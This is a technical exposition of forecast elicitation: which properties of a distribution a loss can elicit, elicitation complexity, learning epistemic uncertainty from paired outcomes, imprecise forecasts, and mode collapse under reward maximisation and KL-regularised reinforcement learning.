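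Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, showed that an evaluation can mislead badly when nobody specifies which property of the distribution to forecast. He simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset value and compared three forecasters. The "statistician" knew the process and reported the true mean every day, while the "optimist" always said 5 and the "pessimist" always said 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error. But the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 to 0.97, and a percentage error about 18 times smaller. The optimist did best when Gneiting divided the error by the forecast instead of the outcome. A fourth forecaster, who had the statistician's knowledge but chose the best report for each loss, did at least as well as the others on every measure. His best report under percentage error was practically zero. This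 is a concern because 52% of the businesses that responded to a 1995 survey Gneiting cites used percentage error.

Percentage error favours low forecasts because dividing by y gives small outcomes more weight. More generally, Gneiting proved that if we multiply a loss by a weight that depends only on the outcome, the new loss elicits the same property of a reweighted distribution, in which each outcome's probability is multiplied by its weight and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. The skill score in the previous section distorts a forecaster's report in this way. Similarly, if a developer counts rare outcomes ten times in the training loss to give them more influence on training, the model learns inflated probabilities for those outcomes. The developer can correct this by dividing each learned probability by its outcome's weight and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

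More than one loss can elicit the same property. Under mild smoothness conditions, the losses that elicit the mean are exactly the Bregman divergences between outcome and report. The pinball loss still elicits a quantile if we first apply the same strictly increasing function to both the report and the outcome. Convex losses are much easier to minimise, but Steinwart, Pasin and colleagues (2014) proved in *Elicitation and Identification of Properties* that the ordinary pinball loss is essentially the only convex loss that elicits a quantile.

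### Level sets

The *level set* of a property at a value r is the set of all distributions for which the property equals r. For example, the level set of the mean at 4 contains every distribution with mean 4. A level set is *convex* if it contains every mixture of two of its members. To draw from a mixture of P and Q, we draw from P with probability λ and from Q otherwise.

An elicitable property must have convex level sets. Write L(t, P) for the expected loss of report t when the outcome comes from P, and suppose that r is the best report under both P and Q. Under the mixture, the expected loss of any report t is

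λ·L(t, P) + (1 − λ)·L(t, Q).

Both terms are smallest at t = r, so their sum is also smallest there, which makes r the best report for the mixture. If the loss elicits the property, then the mixture also has the value r. Steinwart and colleagues credit this observation to Kent Osband's 1985 doctoral thesis on incentives for cost forecasting.

The variance fails this test. A quantity that is certain to be 0 has variance 0, as does one that is certain to be 1, but an even mixture of the two is a fair coin flip, with variance 1/4. Any loss that makes 0 the best report of the variance in both certain cases also makes it the best report for the coin flip, so no loss elicits the variance. In general, the variance of a mixture with weights λ and 1 − λ is the weighted average of the two variances plus λ(1 − λ) times the squared difference between the means. The problem therefore arises only when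 the means differ, as *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) also calculates.

*Entropy* fails on the same example. It measures how spread out a distribution is, using the formula −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. It is 0 when either outcome is certain and log 2, about 0.69, for the fair coin.

The probability of the most likely answer also can't be elicited on its own. It is 0.7 for both (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), but 0.5 for their even mixture, (0.5, 0.5). If a model reports only that it is 70% sure of its best guess, without revealing the guess, no loss computed from that number and the true answer can make honest reporting optimal in every case.

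*Expected shortfall*, a risk measure that banks care about, fails less obviously. Also called conditional value-at-risk, it is the average loss in the worst cases, say the worst 10%. Suppose one portfolio always loses 10, and another loses 20 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. Both have an expected shortfall of 10, because the second portfolio's worst tenth is half 20s and half zeros. In an even mixture of the two distributions, the worst tenth is a quarter 20s and three quarters 10s, so the expected shortfall is 12.5. Gneiting proved in general that expected shortfall isn't elicitable. He suggested that this might explain why so few papers evaluated forecasts of it, despite its popularity in finance.

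### When convex level sets are enough

Nicolas Lambert, David Pennock and Yoav Shoham introduced the term "elicitable" in 2008 and studied properties of distributions over finitely many outcomes. Lambert later extended the theory to continuous quantities, but Steinwart and colleagues found a serious error in his proof and had to use a different approach.

Their theorem covers single-number properties of distributions with bounded densities. The property must change continuously with the distribution, and it must be possible to raise or lower its value by slightly changing any distribution. Under these conditions, every property with convex level sets is elicitable. It is also *identifiable*, which means that some function V(r, y) averages to zero over outcomes y exactly when r is the correct value. For the mean, V is r − y. For the 80% quantile, V is 0.2 when y is below r and −0.8 when it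 is above.

We can build a loss from V by adding up V(t, y) over all values t up to the report, with any positive weight at each t. Schervish's bundle of bets in the previous section is the case where the property is the probability of a yes-or-no event and the weights are the stakes at each price.

Without the continuity condition, a property can have convex level sets even though no loss elicits it. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (2020) gives two kinds of example: the mode of a continuous quantity, and certain descriptions of how a distribution behaves at extreme values.

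There is no comparable theorem for reports made up of several numbers. *Vector-Valued Property Elicitation* (Frongillo and Kash, 2015) shows that convex level sets are not enough in general. For example, with four outcomes, the pair (p₃, p₁ + p₂p₃) has convex level sets, because the second number is a weighted sum of probabilities once p₃ is fixed. But no twice-differentiable loss elicits this pair.

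### Asking for more than one number

If a property isn't elicitable, we can sometimes elicit something else and compute the property from it. For example, no loss directly elicits the squared mean, because certainty of −1 and certainty of 1 both have a squared mean of 1, while their even mixture has a squared mean of 0. But we can elicit the mean and square it.

A loss can elicit the variance indirectly through two reported numbers, the mean r₁ of y and the mean r₂ of y². The expected value of the loss (r₁ − y)² + (r₂ − y²)² is lowest when both reports are correct, and the variance is then r₂ − r₁². For a fair coin coded as 0 and 1, both means are 0.5, so the variance is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. The counterexample no longer applies, because certainty of 0 and certainty of 1 now require different reports.

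Frongillo and Kash (2018), in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, found a repair that covers many other cases. Start with some loss ℓ(a, y) for an answer a, and define the *Bayes risk* of a distribution as the lowest expected loss that any answer can achieve. The variance is the Bayes risk of squared error, because the best answer is the mean and the variance is the average squared distance from it. Similarly, the Bayes risk of the zero-one loss is 1 minus the top probability. A Bayes risk is usually not elicitable by itself, but we can elicit it together with the best answer. Ask for an answer a and its expected loss r, and charge

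H(r) + h(r)·(ℓ(a, y) − r),

where h is any positive, strictly decreasing function and H is a function whose slope is h.

To see why this works when h is smooth, let m be the true expected loss of answer a. The slope of the total expected loss in r is h′(r)·(m − r). Since h is decreasing, the slope is negative when r < m and positive when r > m, so the best report is r = m. The total expected loss is then H(m). Because H is increasing, the forecaster minimizes this loss by choosing the answer with the smallest m.

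If ℓ is the zero-one loss, the forecaster names an answer and the probability that it is wrong. With h(r) = 2 − 2r, her loss is the Brier loss of her confidence, plus 1 if the answer is wrong. This combination also appears in rewards for language models that state their confidence. If the two possible answers have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, naming the likelier one with confidence 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.21 + 0.3 = 0.51. Naming the other with confidence 0.3 is equally honest about the probability, but has an expected loss of 0.21 + 0.7 = 0.91.

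Expected shortfall has the same structure. Suppose a cut-off z carries a charge of z plus ten times any amount by which the portfolio's loss exceeds z. Raising z slightly adds 1 to the charge per unit of z and reduces the expected excess part by 10 times the probability that the loss exceeds z. The best z is therefore the 90% quantile, where that probability is 10%, and the lowest expected charge is the expected shortfall at 10%. For the mixed portfolio above, z = 10 gives 10 + 10 × 0.025 × 10 = 12.5, as before. A forecaster who reports the quantile and the expected shortfall together can therefore be graded properly, as Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel showed in 2016. Frongillo and Kash write that looking carefully at Fissler and Ziegel's loss function inspired the general formula.

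Another option is to give the loss more than one outcome. If y₁ and y₂ are independent draws from the same distribution, the average of (y₁ − y₂)²/2 is the variance, so squared error against that number elicits the variance. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (2017) studies this trade-off between the number of outcomes and the length of the report. This method requires two draws from the same distribution, and a training set often has only one outcome for each prompt. Repeated outcomes also matter for eliciting how sure a forecaster is of her own probabilities.

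### Elicitation complexity

Frongillo and Kash define the *elicitation complexity* of a property as the fewest real numbers we must elicit to compute it. The definition needs a restriction because a single real number can encode an entire distribution. A forecaster could interleave the digits of the probabilities 0.30 and 0.52 to get 0.3502, and we could decode this and score the result with a strictly proper score. Every property would then have complexity 1. Frongillo and Kash rule this out by requiring the elicited numbers to be identifiable, with a slight relaxation for reports like "answer B" that take only finitely many values. Identifiability excludes the interleaved code when there are three or more outcomes, because one equation on the probabilities can't determine the whole distribution.

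Their main values, which assume a sufficiently varied set of possible distributions, are as follows.

| Property | Numbers needed |
|---|---|
| Mean, squared mean, or one quantile | 1 |
| Variance | 2 |
| Expected shortfall | 2 |
| Top probability, with three or more outcomes | 2 |
| k different quantiles | k |
| Weighted average of expected shortfalls at k levels | k + 1 |
| Entropy, with n outcomes | n − 1 |
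| Any property, with n outcomes | at most n − 1 |

The last row holds because, with n outcomes, n − 1 of the probabilities determine the remaining one, and squared error elicits each of them. In general, if k numbers are enough to elicit the best answer under some loss, then k + 1 are enough to elicit both that answer and its Bayes risk, and often k + 1 is the minimum.

Entropy is a single number describing how uncertain a forecaster is, but a loss can elicit it only through a report that determines the whole distribution. Suppose entropy could be computed from an elicitable report, and two different distributions P and Q led to the same report. By the level-set argument, their even mixture would lead to that report too, so all three distributions would have the same entropy. This is impossible, because mixing two different distributions always gives an entropy above the average of theirs.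 Different distributions must therefore lead to different reports. For a question with a thousand possible answers, eliciting entropy takes 999 numbers, while eliciting the top probability takes two.

The sum of the squared probabilities measures how concentrated a distribution is, and it equals the probability that two independent draws are the same. If the loss uses one outcome at a time, eliciting this sum requires a report of n − 1 numbers, where n is the number of possible outcomes. If the loss uses two independent outcomes, one number is enough, because we can score a report of the probability by whether the two draws match.

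These counts don't measure how much data a learner needs or how hard the loss is to minimise. Frongillo and Kash left several questions open, including the complexity of the shortest interval that contains a given share of the probability. They also lacked a general theory for convex losses that aren't smooth.

### The mode of a continuous quantity

With a finite list of answers, the zero-one loss elicits the mode, and it is essentially the only loss that does. For a continuous quantity such as a temperature, the mode is the value where the density is highest. The zero-one loss can't elicit this mode, because every exact report is wrong with probability 1 and the loss can't distinguish between reports. Counting a report as right when it falls within a fixed tolerance of the outcome elicits the midpoint of the interval, twice as wide as the tolerance, that contains the most probability. That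 midpoint may be far from the peak.

Gneiting did not know whether some other loss would elicit the mode. Claudio Heinrich proved in 2014 that none does if the true distribution can have any density. His argument used a very tall, thin spike in the density, which can be the mode even if the outcome has only, say, a one-in-a-million chance of falling in it. Even a large sample can easily contain no points from such a spike.

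In *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (2021), Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler showed that no loss elicits the mode even when only continuous densities with a single peak are allowed. The result therefore does not depend on distributions like those above, which real quantities may rarely have.

The proof that no loss elicits the mode uses nearly flat densities. Suppose a loss did elicit the mode. Take two points, x₁ and x₂, and a density that is almost uniform on an interval containing both, with a slight peak at x₁. Reporting x₁ must then have a lower expected loss than reporting x₂. If we move the peak to x₂, the order must reverse. As we flatten the peaks, both densities approach the same uniform distribution, so the two reports must have the same expected loss under it. This holds for every interval containing both points. By comparing an interval with a slightly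 longer one, we find that the two reports have the same loss for almost every outcome that isn't between the points. A further step covers the outcomes in between. Any two reports therefore have the same loss for almost every outcome, so the loss can't elicit anything.

In *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, Dearborn and Frongillo (2018) proved that no finite list of identifiable numbers determines the mode, even if the distribution is a mixture of normal curves. For a report of k numbers, they build a density from more than k separate bumps. Keeping the report unchanged imposes only k linear equations on the heights of the bumps, so it is always possible to change the heights in a way that preserves the report but makes a different bump the tallest. The same argument applies to the midpoint of the most probable interval, even though the zero-one loss with a tolerance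 elicits that midpoint directly.

Dearborn and Frongillo also tried that loss on simulated data. Their distribution had a narrow peak near −2 and a broad one near 2, and the narrow one was about 3% higher. For tolerances of 0.1 and below, they drew 10,000 observations in each of 1,000 trials and chose the report with the lowest average loss. It was nearer to the true mode than to the other peak in only 424 to 447 trials, depending on the tolerance, which is worse than chance. This is a hard case by design, since the peaks are almost equally high and observations have more places to cluster by chance around the broad one. Dearborn and Frongillo note that good guarantees exist for estimating the mode under stronger assumptions, such as a density with a single peak. Many of the methods with these guarantees change the estimator as the sample grows, which a fixed loss can't do.

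A language model has finitely many possible outputs if we limit their length, so the zero-one loss in principle elicits the most probable text. But there are so many possible texts that even the most probable one might be too improbable to appear in a sample of realistic size. In that case, the theorem about continuous quantities seems a better guide to practice than the one about finite lists.

### Choosing between a summary and the whole distribution

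If we elicit the whole distribution with a strictly proper score, we can compute any property from it, elicitable or not. This is easy for a multiple-choice question, since a distribution over five options takes only four numbers. It is also convenient when people will use the same forecast for different purposes. A repair estimate of 5 days that came from the pinball loss is a single quantile, so a customer who needs the mean can't compute it from that estimate.

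Grading a distribution only on a summary, such as its mean, does much less to elicit the whole distribution. Gneiting proved that if a loss elicits a property, we can get a proper score by computing that property from the reported distribution and applying the loss to it. But the score usually isn't strictly proper. Suppose a repair takes 4 days on average but never exactly 4 days. If we grade the reported distribution by the squared error of its mean, a forecast that the repair will certainly take 4 days scores as well as the true distribution.

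Training directly on a summary can still be better if the model can't represent the true distribution. Suppose a developer fits a normal curve to the repair times with the log score and unlimited data. The curve has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of about 5.5, so its 80% quantile is 8.7 days. The true value is 5, which a model trained directly with the pinball loss would output. The normal curve has the right mean but the wrong shape, and the quantile depends on the shape.

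Two ways of eliciting the same summary can also differ in how much small model errors affect the result. Suppose a quantity has mean 100 and variance 1, so its average square is 10,001. If the model reports the mean correctly but gets the average square wrong by 0.01%, the computed variance is roughly 0 or 2. Eliciting the mean and variance directly, with the joint loss above, avoids subtracting two large, nearly equal numbers.

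The same limits apply to evaluation. Steinwart and colleagues point out that elicitability matters whenever an average loss is used to choose settings or test a model, however the model was trained. If a leaderboard receives only a reported variance or entropy and one outcome per question, averaging a loss over questions can't reliably reward the best reports. And if it scores one estimate by both squared and absolute error, even a model with the correct distribution often can't minimize both expected losses. Gneiting recommends telling forecasters in advance which loss or property will be used, and letting them submit a different answer for each. In the repair example, a forecaster would submit 4 days for squared error and 2 days for absolute error.

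## Why single outcomes cannot reveal how sure a model is of its probabilities

A forecaster who has tossed a coin thousands of times and found it fair will report a 0.5 chance of heads, and so will one who has never seen the coin and has no idea which way it leans. Under a strictly proper score, 0.5 is the best report for both. Yet watching one more toss barely helps the informed forecaster predict the next one. If the ignorant forecaster considers every bias equally likely, it raises her chance of guessing the next toss correctly from 1/2 to 2/3.

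The randomness of the coin is *aleatoric uncertainty*, and a forecaster's ignorance about the coin is *epistemic uncertainty*. More data can reduce only epistemic uncertainty. As *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes, no further training data would let a language model predict a fair coin's flips with more than 50% accuracy. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example in which a model sees an X-ray and predicts a 50% chance that the bone needs a cast. The scan itself may be ambiguous, or it may show a clear case that the model can't interpret.

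A model could express the difference with a *second-order report*, a distribution over probabilities. For a coin known to be fair, the report puts all its weight on 0.5, while for a coin whose bias is completely unknown, it might spread the weight evenly from 0 to 1. Can a loss make the honest second-order report the best one?

### One toss depends only on the average

Suppose a loss L(R, y) grades a second-order report R on one toss y. A forecaster has some belief about the coin's bias, and the average of that belief is m. She therefore expects heads with probability m, and the expected loss of any report R is

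m·L(R, heads) + (1 − m)·L(R, tails).

For any given report, the expected loss depends on the forecaster's belief about the probability only through its mean, m. A uniform belief and certainty that the probability is 0.5 both have m = 0.5, so each report has the same expected loss under both beliefs. If the uniform report were uniquely best for a forecaster with the uniform belief, it would also be uniquely best for a forecaster who is certain, and she would have to misreport her belief to minimize her expected loss. Therefore, no loss computed from one outcome is strictly proper for second-order reports.

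More cases do not help if each has only one outcome. Suppose a model gives 50% to a group of scans it can't tell apart. Half of them will need a cast whether every scan is ambiguous or half clearly need one and half clearly don't, so even a million single labels would look the same in both situations.

Researchers had nevertheless proposed many losses for training second-order predictors. A typical one averages an ordinary loss over probabilities drawn from the report. With the Brier loss, this average equals the squared error of the report's mean plus the report's variance, so expressing uncertainty about the probability always increases the loss. The ignorant forecaster expects a loss of 1/3 if she reports her uniform belief and 1/4 if she claims to be certain that the probability is 0.5.

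To counter this, developers add a penalty equal to λ times the KL divergence of the report from the uniform distribution. But then λ sets the width of the report. If the report can take any shape, the best one is roughly a normal curve around the observed frequency with variance λ/2. With λ = 0.02, its standard deviation is 0.1 whether there have been ten tosses or ten million.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) tried to prove in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* that no reasonable loss avoids these problems. For questions with a finite list of answers, their theorem covers two families of losses:

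- Losses that change almost continuously with the report and are always lower for the report whose average gave more probability to what happened. These tend to favour overconfident reports.
- Losses that sometimes favour the report that gave less probability to what happened, and that also treat errors on different answers roughly alike. With two possible answers, this means that one report beats another whatever happens, so nobody would ever give the losing report, even if it were honest. Losses with a large λ are of this kind, and they tend to favour reports that are too flat.

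The theorem's claim that no loss in either family is even proper is too strong. The Brier loss of the report's average belongs to the first family and is proper, though not strictly proper because it ignores the report's spread. Bengs and colleagues concede that their conditions do not rule out every possible loss, but the averaging argument above rules out every strictly proper one without either condition.

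Bengs and colleagues attribute the failure to the loss comparing a distribution over probabilities with an outcome, when it would need to compare that distribution with observed probabilities. They argue that such observations can't exist because a given case has only one true probability. They conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian, starting from a prior that influences the answer.

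In *Calibration “resolves” epistemic uncertainty* (2024), Jessica Hullman accepts the result but thinks second-order distributions remain useful for communicating beliefs and diagnosing a model's failures. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) similarly warns against concluding that information has no value to decision-makers just because one framework can't accommodate it. The coin example supports both papers, since only the ignorant forecaster should pay to watch a toss.

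### Two tosses of the same coin

If the coin lands heads with probability p, the chance of heads on two flips in a row is p². The average of p² over all values of p from 0 to 1 is 1/3, while a fair coin gives 1/4.

| Event | Certain that the bias is 0.5 | Every bias equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on one toss | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two heads | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| One head and one tail | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Two tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |
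| Heads again after a first head | 1/2 | 2/3 |

If a belief about a coin's chance of heads has mean m and variance v, the probability of two heads is m² + v. We can therefore ask for the probabilities of pairs of flips, grade them with a strictly proper score, and compute the variance from the answer. Under the log loss on ordered pairs, the ignorant forecaster expects a loss of 1.330 if she is honest and 1.386 if she claims to know that the coin is fair. The informed forecaster expects a loss of 1.386 if he is honest and 1.445 if he claims ignorance.

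We can learn about the spread of biases from two tosses only if both come from the same coin. If a mint produces every bias equally often and we toss two of its coins once each, the chance of two heads is 1/4, just as it would be if every coin were fair.

Two tosses reveal only the mean and variance of a belief about a coin's bias. Suppose a forecaster thinks that the bias is either 0.2113 or 0.7887, with equal probability. Her predictions for two and three tosses match, to within rounding, those of a uniform belief over biases from 0 to 1. They first differ at four tosses, where she gives four heads a probability of 0.194 and the uniform belief gives 0.2. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that k outcomes per case are enough to recover the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵏ, and that the remaining error in the whole distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

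### Training a model on pairs

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) turns the two-toss idea into a training method. It uses the log score to train a model to predict two independent answers to the same question, and the model sees the first answer before predicting the second. A model that already knows the probabilities of the answers gains nothing from seeing the first one, so the amount by which its prediction changes shows how much it didn't know.

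The variance equals the probability of an answer multiplied by the increase in that probability after the model sees the same answer once. For the ignorant forecaster's coin, this is 0.5 × (2/3 − 1/2) = 1/12, the variance of the uniform belief. Johnson and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated on pairs exactly when it is *second-order calibrated*, meaning that for each group of cases it treats alike, it correctly reports the average of the true probabilities and how much they vary.

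This definition also answers the objection that a case has only one true probability. Each coin has one bias, but the bias can vary across a hundred coins that the model can't distinguish. That spread is a fact about the world, and it can be measured by tossing each coin twice.

In the first experiment, more than 50 people had labelled each image, so the true share of people choosing each label was known fairly precisely. The models had to predict those shares and estimate their own squared error. In a harder version, Johnson and colleagues scrambled the centre of each image and added extra classes.

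| Method | Predicted and actual error, original images | Predicted and actual error, harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among eight separately trained networks | 0.014 and 0.053 | 0.014 and 0.148 |
| Evidential deep learning, which uses a second-order loss | 0.053 and 0.430 | 0.031 and 0.418 |
| Best model trained on pairs | 0.054 and 0.052 | 0.153 and 0.150 |

The eight networks' error nearly tripled on the harder images, but their disagreement did not increase. The pair-trained model estimated its error well in both versions and was as accurate as the best alternatives.

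In a second experiment, Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model (19 million parameters) on requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". The correct replies varied at random between statements like "That's an even number" and "Sure, that is the number 6". A low probability for a reply could mean either that the model hadn't learned the digit or that there were many ways to answer. To separate the two, they divided the probability of a reply by its probability after the model had seen the same reply once. Suppose the model gives each of the ten digits the same probability, and people use a certain phrasing a fifth of the time. A reply that states the digit in that phrasing has a probability of 0.02 at first and 0.2 after the model has seen it. The ratio is 0.1, which is the chance that the digit is right, because the probability of the phrasing cancels out.

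In general, for a calibrated model, 1 minus the average ratio is an upper limit on the share of false replies. The trained model's share mostly stayed within this limit, and filtering its replies by the ratio left fewer false ones than filtering by probability or by agreement among samples. But for some replies the ratio exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model. In rare cases it reached about 10,000, usually because the first reply was malformed.

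In the third experiment, a model imitated experts who crossed a frozen lake while avoiding an unsafe patch. The model could see the patch only half the time. When it couldn't, plain imitation would have made it cross at random, but with a filter on the ratio, it went around the lake.

Ahdritz and colleagues generalise the method from two labels to k. To apply it to an existing predictor, they group the cases that receive the same prediction, collect k labels for each case in a separate sample, and use the observed mixture of label frequencies as the second-order report. This report splits the model's total uncertainty into randomness in the outcomes and the model's ignorance. If we measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), the ignorant forecaster's total is 1/4, of which 1/6 is the average randomness of the coins and 1/12 is ignorance. Two labels per case are enough for this split. The guarantee applies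 to the average over a group, so it doesn't establish whether a particular scan is ambiguous. They tested the method on image classification.

*The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) also relies on two labels per case. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) proposes a weaker test that needs only one label per case. It checks whether, among all cases with the same second-order report, the outcome's frequency matches the report's mean. A model with calibrated probabilities could pass this test even if it attached the same made-up spread to all of them.

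### Where a second outcome can come from

Several people can label the same image, and a large model can answer the same question many times for a smaller model that is learning to imitate it. But a patient has only one health outcome, a limitation that Ahdritz and colleagues regard as inherent to the problem. Using labels from several people also changes what the model's reported probabilities describe. Two doctors' opinions on an X-ray measure how much doctors disagree, and doctors who share a mistaken belief will agree with each other.

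Sampling a language model twice does not supply the missing outcome either. If a model outputs "heads" in half of its samples, this only shows its first-order probability again and gives no information about the coin. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) instead generates several clarifications of an ambiguous question and several replies to each, and treats the ambiguity of the question as the aleatoric part of the uncertainty. This measures uncertainty about what the user meant, which is different from the randomness of an outcome in the world.

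Ordinary training text sometimes contains repeated outcomes. If a document lists twenty tosses of one coin, next-token prediction scores the model on the whole sequence, and the model does best if it updates on the early tosses as much as its uncertainty about the coin's bias warrants. Johnson and colleagues suggest collecting paired answers for fine-tuning and expect the method to work for large models, but their language experiment was far smaller and used artificial data.

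A single stated confidence is enough for a question with one fixed answer, such as which of two rivers is longer, because a second outcome would only repeat the first. Treating answers as fixed fails when they vary. On the original images, a baseline that did this for every label estimated an error of 0.142 when the actual error was 0.065.

### Reporting a range of probabilities

A forecaster may not want to assign weights to the possible biases. She might say only that the chance of rain is between 0.5 and 0.7, which is an *imprecise forecast*. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no real-valued score is strictly proper for such forecasts. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove a similar result in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*. They call a score proper if reporting her true range does at least as well as any other report under every probability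 in that range, and they show that such a score can't depend on the report.

For a yes-or-no event, let G(q) again be the expected score of an honest report of q. The report "anywhere from 0 to 1", like any fixed report, has an expected score that is a straight line in q. That line can't rise above G, or a forecaster who is certain of q would gain by reporting the whole range. It can't fall below G either, or a forecaster with no idea would do better, at some q, by reporting that q. So G must be a straight line. A proper scoring rule can distinguish between precise reports only if G bends, so this rule gives all precise reports the same score.

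Singh and colleagues get around the result by involving the person who will use the forecast. She needs a method for turning a range of probabilities into a decision, such as using the midpoint or preparing for the worst case. If she announces her method and pays the forecaster a share of what she earns, an honest report is optimal, but other reports can do equally well. Under the midpoint method, for example, a range of 0.5 to 0.7 leads to the same decision as a single probability of 0.6. Singh and colleagues therefore have her announce only a lottery over methods and draw one after she receives the report.

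Suppose a forecaster reports a range of probabilities, and the scorer then picks a random point in that range and applies the Brier loss to it. The forecaster calculates her expected loss using the matching point in her own range. If her own range is 0.5 to 0.7 and the draw lands a quarter of the way up, she uses 0.55. Averaged over the possible draws, her expected loss is lowest only if she reports her true range, and reporting 0.6 alone would raise it by about 0.003.

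This depends on the forecaster using the draw to set how she weighs her range. If she settles on 0.6 whenever money is at stake, her best report is 0.6, whatever the draw. Singh and colleagues leave machine learning applications for future work, and training a model on this loss would have the same problem. The data contain one frequency for each group of cases the model can't tell apart, so minimising the average loss would move both ends of the range to that frequency.

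## What reward maximisation makes a model output

In the rain forecast example, GRPO pushed a policy towards always answering "rain", even though the policy already answered "rain" as often as it rained. Always answering "rain" maximises the expected reward, so a better training algorithm would only reach the same result faster.

### Why a single output is always optimal

Let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives to output y, and R(y) the average reward for that output. If the reward also depends on a random outcome, such as tomorrow's weather, R(y) is the average over that outcome. The policy's expected reward is

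J(π) = Σ π(y)·R(y).

The expected reward is an average of the rewards, weighted by the policy's probabilities. It can't exceed the largest reward, so a policy that always gives the output with the highest reward does at least as well as any other.

Suppose we want a reward for which a 70/30 split between two outputs is the only best policy. Both outputs must have the highest reward, because otherwise moving probability to a better one would raise the expected reward J. But then always giving the first output is just as good as the split. So no fixed reward per output is strictly proper for the policy's distribution. A strictly proper reward would have to depend on the policy's own probabilities or on a whole group of samples.

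The expected log score on data is Σ Q(y)·log π(y), where Q is the distribution the data come from and π is the policy. It weights each output by its probability under Q instead of under π, and the logarithm makes it curved in π. When rain has probability 0.7, moving the policy from 70% to 80% "rain" raises the expected reward from 0.58 to 0.62 but lowers the expected log score from −0.61 to −0.64.

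Plain reward maximisation makes a model concentrate nearly all its probability on one or a few outputs. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, called this "distribution collapse" and considered it a flaw in the objective. Most later papers call it *mode collapse*.

Often many outputs tie for the highest reward. A checker for mathematics gives 1 to every correct solution, so only their total probability matters, and every way of dividing it among them is equally good. Training still tends to favour one of them. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed idealised training without sampling noise. They found that the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes at the rate

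p₁a₁ − p₂a₂,

where p is an outcome's probability and a is its reward minus the policy's average reward. If two right answers have the same reward, the likelier one gains faster. Suppose a policy starts with 50% and 30% on two right answers and 20% on a wrong one. By the time the wrong answer has fallen to 2%, the ratio between the right answers has grown from 5:3 to about 3:1.

Sinha and colleagues overstate this growth when they call it exponential, because *a* shrinks as the wrong answers disappear. Adding an entropy bonus or a KL penalty gives the objective a different optimum, although they argue that these terms only soften the collapse.

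### The optimum under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty of weight β towards the reference model, π_ref, the objective becomes

Σ π(y)·R(y) − β·Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The second sum contains the logarithm of the policy's own probabilities, so the objective is now curved. Since R(y) equals β·log exp(R(y)/β), we can move the reward inside the logarithm:

−β·Σ π(y)·log[π(y) / (π_ref(y)·exp(R(y)/β))].

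Let Z be the sum of π_ref(y)·exp(R(y)/β) over all outputs. Dividing by Z turns the bottom of the fraction into a probability distribution,

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

and the objective equals −β times the KL divergence between π and π*, plus the constant β·log Z. The unique best policy is therefore π* itself, where the divergence is zero.

Korbak and colleagues read this formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, exp(R/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. In their view, this explains how the penalty avoids collapse. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) relies on the same equivalence. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) goes further and concludes that the policy cannot collapse, because every output the reference model can produce keeps a probability above zero.

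That is true, but the probability can be absurdly small. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare two outputs under the best policy. Z cancels, which leaves

π*(1)/π*(2) = [π_ref(1)/π_ref(2)] × exp((R(1) − R(2))/β).

Suppose the reference model gives two outputs the same probability, and one earns 0.1 more reward. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the output with more reward becomes e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³, times as likely as the other. A reward model trained on human preferences rarely gives two replies exactly the same score, so a trivial difference can determine which one the trained model produces.

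If two outputs have equal rewards, the exponential is 1, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as under the reference model, whatever the value of β. For example, if the reference model gives one right answer 1,000 times the probability of another, so does the best policy.

### Writing the target into the reward

An *entropy bonus* adds η times the policy's entropy to the expected reward. This is the same as a KL penalty towards a uniform reference model, apart from a constant, so the best policy is proportional to exp(R(y)/η). If we know the target distribution p and set the reward to log p(y), the best policy is proportional to p(y)^(1/η).

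With an entropy weight of η = 1, the optimal policy is exactly p, because Σ π(y)·log p(y) plus the entropy of π equals minus the KL divergence between π and p. A smaller weight sharpens the distribution and a larger one flattens it. For a target of 70% "rain", a weight of 0.5 gives 84% and a weight of 2 gives 60%. With no entropy bonus, the policy outputs "rain" every time, even though the reward was computed from the right distribution.

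If the objective has a KL penalty instead of an entropy bonus, the reward must also cancel the effect of the reference model π_ref. Setting R(y) = β·log(p(y)/π_ref(y)) makes p the best policy.

None of this elicits an unknown distribution, because whoever computes the reward must already know p. An entropy bonus doesn't make the ordinary reward for a right answer proper either. In the rain forecast, a bonus with weight 0.47 happens to make 70% "rain" the best policy, but if the chance of rain is 90%, the best policy with the same weight is 84% "rain".

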